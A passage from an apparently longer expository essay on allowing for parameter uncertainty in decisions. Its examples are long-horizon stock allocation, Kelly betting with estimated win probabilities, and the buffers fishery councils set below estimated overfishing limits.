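Uncertainty about estimated parameters has a large effect on saving plans. Pástor and Stambaugh considered an investor with a relative risk aversion of 8 and a 30-year horizon who fixes a schedule of shareholdings in advance, as target-date retirement funds do. If the investor treated the estimates as exact, they would start with about 85% in shares and finish with 30% to 40%. An investor who allowed for uncertainty would start with 57% and finish with 7%. Both maximise ordinary expected utility, so the second investor's caution involves no extra variance penalty.

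Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch (2015), in *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same returns. They used different priors and assumed that a fall in share prices tends to accompany a rise in expected returns. Under these assumptions, the predictive variance per year fell as the horizon lengthened to about 30 years, then rose, but at 50 years it was still below the one-year figure. They got similar results with two priors taken from Pástor and Stambaugh's work, in a model without dividend yields or interest rates.

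Whether shares become riskier with time depends largely on how long changes in the expected return last. Carvalho and colleagues found that they do become riskier if more than about 94% of a change carries over to the next year, and that the data provide little information about this number. Pástor and Stambaugh's posterior peaks at about 90%, so a modest difference in beliefs can change the conclusion. With a relative risk aversion of 5, a 30-year investor who assumed 94.5% would hold slightly less than half their wealth in shares, while one with Carvalho and colleagues' more informative prior would hold over 70%.

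Other restrictions on the prior also affect how risky shares look over long periods. In *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020) required the expected return on shares never to fall below that on safe assets, and found that shares are less volatile over longer periods. In *Are stocks riskier over the long run?*, Avramov, Cederburg and Lučivjanská (2018) drew their priors from economic theories of share prices. Shares looked safer over long periods under two of these theories and riskier under a third.

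This dispute is about the predictive distribution, so choosing a value of λ can't settle it. Even with two centuries of data, the sign of the horizon effect depends on the prior, so a saver has good reason to check a plan under several priors. A saver who calculated a one-year variance penalty and used it for 30 years would miss the horizon effect under all of them.

### Growth and variance

Variance also matters because investment returns multiply. Suppose a fund gains 40% or loses 30% each year with equal probability. Its average return is 5%, so £100 grows to an average of about £13,000 over 100 years. But a gain followed by a loss turns £100 into £98, so an investor with 50 good years and 50 bad ones ends up with £36. The average is much higher because it includes a few extremely lucky outcomes.

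The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of one plus the return. For a return R that isn't too large, log(1 + R) is about R − R²/2, and averaging gives

growth rate ≈ mean return − ½ × variance of return

when the mean is small. For this fund, the formula gives −1.1% a year and the exact figure is −1.0%. An investor who maximises growth therefore uses the penalised score with λ = 1. If the rest of the money stays in cash that earns nothing, the best share to put in the fund is about the mean divided by the variance, which is 41%, or 42% exactly. Fifty good and fifty bad years would then turn £100 into £280.

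Maximising growth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility, so the variance penalty here approximates curved utility. It applies to the total variance of a single year's return. The T² effect disappears for an investor with logarithmic utility who can adjust their holdings every year, because the logarithm of final wealth is a sum of yearly terms and the average of each term depends only on that year's predictive distribution. This investor could ignore the dispute about 30-year variance. The savers in those calculations had relative risk aversions of 5 and 8, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility, and had to fix their holdings in advance.

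### Betting on an estimated probability

The Kelly criterion, which the researcher John Kelly proposed in 1956, applies the same idea to bets. Suppose a winning bet returns a profit of b times the stake, and a gambler stakes a fraction f of their money. If the probability of winning is p, the growth rate is

p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The stake that maximises the expected growth rate is a fraction p − (1 − p)/b of the gambler's money, where p is the probability of winning and b is the net odds. At even odds this is 2p − 1. A gambler who is unsure about p should average the growth rate over its posterior distribution. Because the growth rate is linear in p, this average depends only on the posterior mean, not on the variance. At even odds, a gambler who is certain that p is 0.6 and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 should therefore both stake 20% of their money.

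Chu, Wu and Swartz derive this rule for sports betting in *Modified Kelly Fraction*. In their example, a gambler has won 100 of 180 bets, and each winning bet pays a profit of 0.909 times the stake. Using the raw success rate of 55.6%, the gambler would stake 6.7% of their money. A prior centred on 50%, with the weight of 100 past bets, shrinks the estimate to a posterior mean of 53.6%, and this shrinkage alone reduces the stake to 2.5%.

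Chu and colleagues note that other loss functions can give very different stakes. If the gambler minimised the squared distance from the ideal stake instead of maximising growth, the stake in this example would be about 3.9%. This is the average of the ideal stake over the possible values of p, and uncertainty about p raises it because the ideal stake can't fall below zero.

*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) shows that gamblers who use estimated probabilities should cut their stakes. The paper holds the true probability fixed and lets the estimate vary, as it would across samples. As with plug-in portfolios, errors in the estimate reduce average growth even when they average zero.

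A short calculation gives the size of the cut at even odds. Write s for the correct stake, 2p − 1, and σ for the standard error of the estimated probability. The estimated stake has mean s and variance 4σ², and growth from a stake f is roughly sf − f²/2. The best multiple of the estimated stake is therefore about

s² / (s² + 4σ²)

If p is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5 when σ is 0.2 and 0.94 when σ is 0.05. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* recalculates Baker and McHale's curves numerically and finds about half the Kelly stake in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. The formula has the same form as the best multiple of a plug-in portfolio, and both depend on an unknown quantity, which for the gambler is the true p.

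The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* cites this work to argue that gamblers who are uncertain about p should always bet less. In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski objects that someone with logarithmic utility and well-calibrated probabilities should bet the full Kelly amount. The blogger eventually traces the disagreement to the two averages. Baker and McHale's formula evaluates each stake at the true probability, while Demski uses the gambler's own estimate. Demski calls the first approach a "God's-eye view" that no gambler can take.

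Both calculations are correct, but a gambler should not combine them. Suppose the true probabilities of winning even-odds bets have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gambler's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. An estimate of 0.6 then gives a posterior mean of 0.55.

| Stake | How the gambler arrives at it | Average growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Kelly with the raw estimate | −0.01% |
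| 10% | Kelly with the posterior mean | 0.50% |
| 5% | Half Kelly with the posterior mean | 0.38% |

Halving the raw stake is a large improvement, but halving the Bayesian stake as well loses a quarter of the growth. Morse shows that a fraction of the Kelly stake equals the full Kelly stake for a probability that is a weighted average of the gambler's estimate and the bookmaker's. In this example, half Kelly with the raw estimate gives the two equal weight.

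Baker and McHale report that smaller stakes also beat raw Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data, though they don't necessarily beat Bayesian stakes. Their proof assumes that the gambler can bet on either side. For some other risk-averse utility functions, their analysis allows for cases where bets should be increased instead of reduced.

### A buffer for fish stocks

In a fishery, catching too much can do more harm than catching too little. To allow for this, the 2006 version of American fisheries law explicitly requires scientific committees to account for uncertainty in the overfishing limit (the catch above which overfishing occurs) when they recommend a catch, according to Ralston and Punt in *Some aspects of scientific uncertainty in west coast stock assessments*.

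The Pacific council's method, which *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) explains, treats the error in the estimated limit as lognormal, so that its logarithm is normal with standard deviation σ. If the council accepts a probability P of setting the catch above the true limit, then

recommended catch = estimated limit × exp(σ × z)

where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability P. At P = 45%, z is −0.126. With σ at 0.36, the multiplier is 0.956, so the buffer is about 4%. With σ at 1.0, it is 0.882 and the buffer is about 12%. This is a lower-confidence-bound rule on a logarithmic scale, with a k of only 0.126.

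The figure of 0.36 comes from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011), which measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. It used estimates of past fish biomass as a stand-in for the overfishing limit. Comparing assessments captures some model error that a single model's posterior would miss, but not errors that every assessment shares. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) extends the approach to out-of-date assessments. It simulates stocks fished at 95.6% of the estimated limit to find how the buffer should change as an assessment ages.

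The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (MAFMC, 2015) describes a rule that separates beliefs from values by having scientists estimate the uncertainty and the council choose the acceptable probability of overfishing. The rule also takes the biology of the stock into account.

Researchers test such rules by simulating a fish population together with the assessments and catch limits that follow from it. *Accounting for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Using Management Strategy Evaluation* (McGilliard, 2014) applies this approach to rules based on an accepted probability. *Evaluating the impact of buffers to account for scientific uncertainty* (2012) scores each buffer for red king crab in Alaska on short- and long-term catches, discounted revenue, the chance of overfishing, and the chance that the weight of mature males falls below half the level that gives the largest sustainable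 catch.

The accepted probability of overfishing is a poor guide to its severity, so several measures are necessary. Suppose the council uses a σ of 0.36 when the true value is 0.72. The chance of exceeding the true limit rises only from 45% to 47%, but in the worst 5% of cases the catch is at least 3.1 times the true limit, compared with 1.7 times if σ is 0.36. A biased estimate of the limit affects the probability much more. If assessments overstate the limit by 10%, the chance of exceeding the true limit rises from 45% to 56%, because the 4% buffer is smaller than the bias.

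### Does the buffer exceed what expected utility recommends?

Suppose each tonne caught above the true limit costs society a, and each tonne of safe catch left in the sea costs c. Raising the recommended catch by a tonne costs a if it is already above the true limit, which has probability P, and saves c otherwise. The best catch balances the two, so aP = c(1 − P), which gives

P = c / (a + c)

Accepting a 45% chance of overfishing therefore maximises expected utility for someone who considers an excess tonne 1.22 times as bad as a forgone one. If they considered the two equally bad, P would be 50% and there would be no buffer, however uncertain the limit.

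The next table applies this formula to two more cautious rules that Ralston and colleagues describe. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for baleen whales near the 40th percentile of a posterior distribution. American rules on harm to marine mammals use the 20th percentile of an abundance estimate.

| Percentile | Reduction at σ = 0.36 | Reduction at σ = 1.0 | Implied cost of excess relative to shortfall |
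|---|---|---|---|
| 45th | 4% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 40th | 9% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 20th | 26% | 57% | 4 |

None of these ratios seems excessive for a resource that might collapse. Ordinary expected utility is therefore enough to justify the fishery buffer, which may well be too small.

It looks smaller still if the harm accelerates as the catch rises further above the limit. Let x be the logarithm of the catch divided by the true limit, and let the loss be exp(ax) − ax − 1. The loss is zero at the true limit, and grows exponentially above it but roughly in proportion to x far below it. With a lognormal estimate, the catch that minimises the expected loss satisfies

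log(catch) = log(estimated limit) − (a/2) × σ²

This is a variance penalty with λ = a, and it follows exactly from expected utility. If a is 0.7, catching twice the true limit is about 1.4 times as bad as catching half of it. The buffer is then 4% at σ = 0.36, the same as the Pacific council's, but 30% at σ = 1.0, where the council's is 12%. A council that weighs errors this way but accepts a 45% chance of overfishing for every stock will set too small a buffer for the stocks it understands least.

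If scientists have already lowered the estimated limit to be safe, adding a further buffer is a mistake because it counts the same asymmetry twice.

### Losses that persist

A fishery council can also repeat its errors, since it may use one assessment to set catches for several years. If the error in the estimated limit stays the same, a 45% chance of overfishing this year is also a 45% chance of overfishing for five years running. If the errors were independent each year, that chance would be only 2%. A stock that can survive one year of overfishing may not survive five, so the buffer should be larger when uncertainty persists than when it changes every year. Planting one untested variety on every plot has the same effect.

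Irreversible losses can justify caution even for someone who only wants the highest average catch, if they can learn about the risk before taking it. Suppose a fishery has ten years to run and can take either 10 or 8 units a year. There is a 10% chance that taking 10 will destroy the stock after the first year. Taking 10 every year gives an average total of 91, while taking 8 every year gives a certain 80. But if a survey in the first year will reveal whether the higher catch is safe, the best plan is to take 8 that year, then 10 a year if it is safe and 8 if it is not. This gives an average total of 96.2.

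In the fishery, the chance to learn favours caution, whereas it favoured playing the uncertain slot machine. The player could learn about the machine only by playing it, and would lose little in a few bad rounds. The fishery manager learns from the survey whatever the catch, and a collapse would leave nothing to fish. Without the survey, a manager who maximises the average catch should take 10 every year, but one who penalises the variance of the ten-year total will take 8 every year once λ exceeds 0.03.
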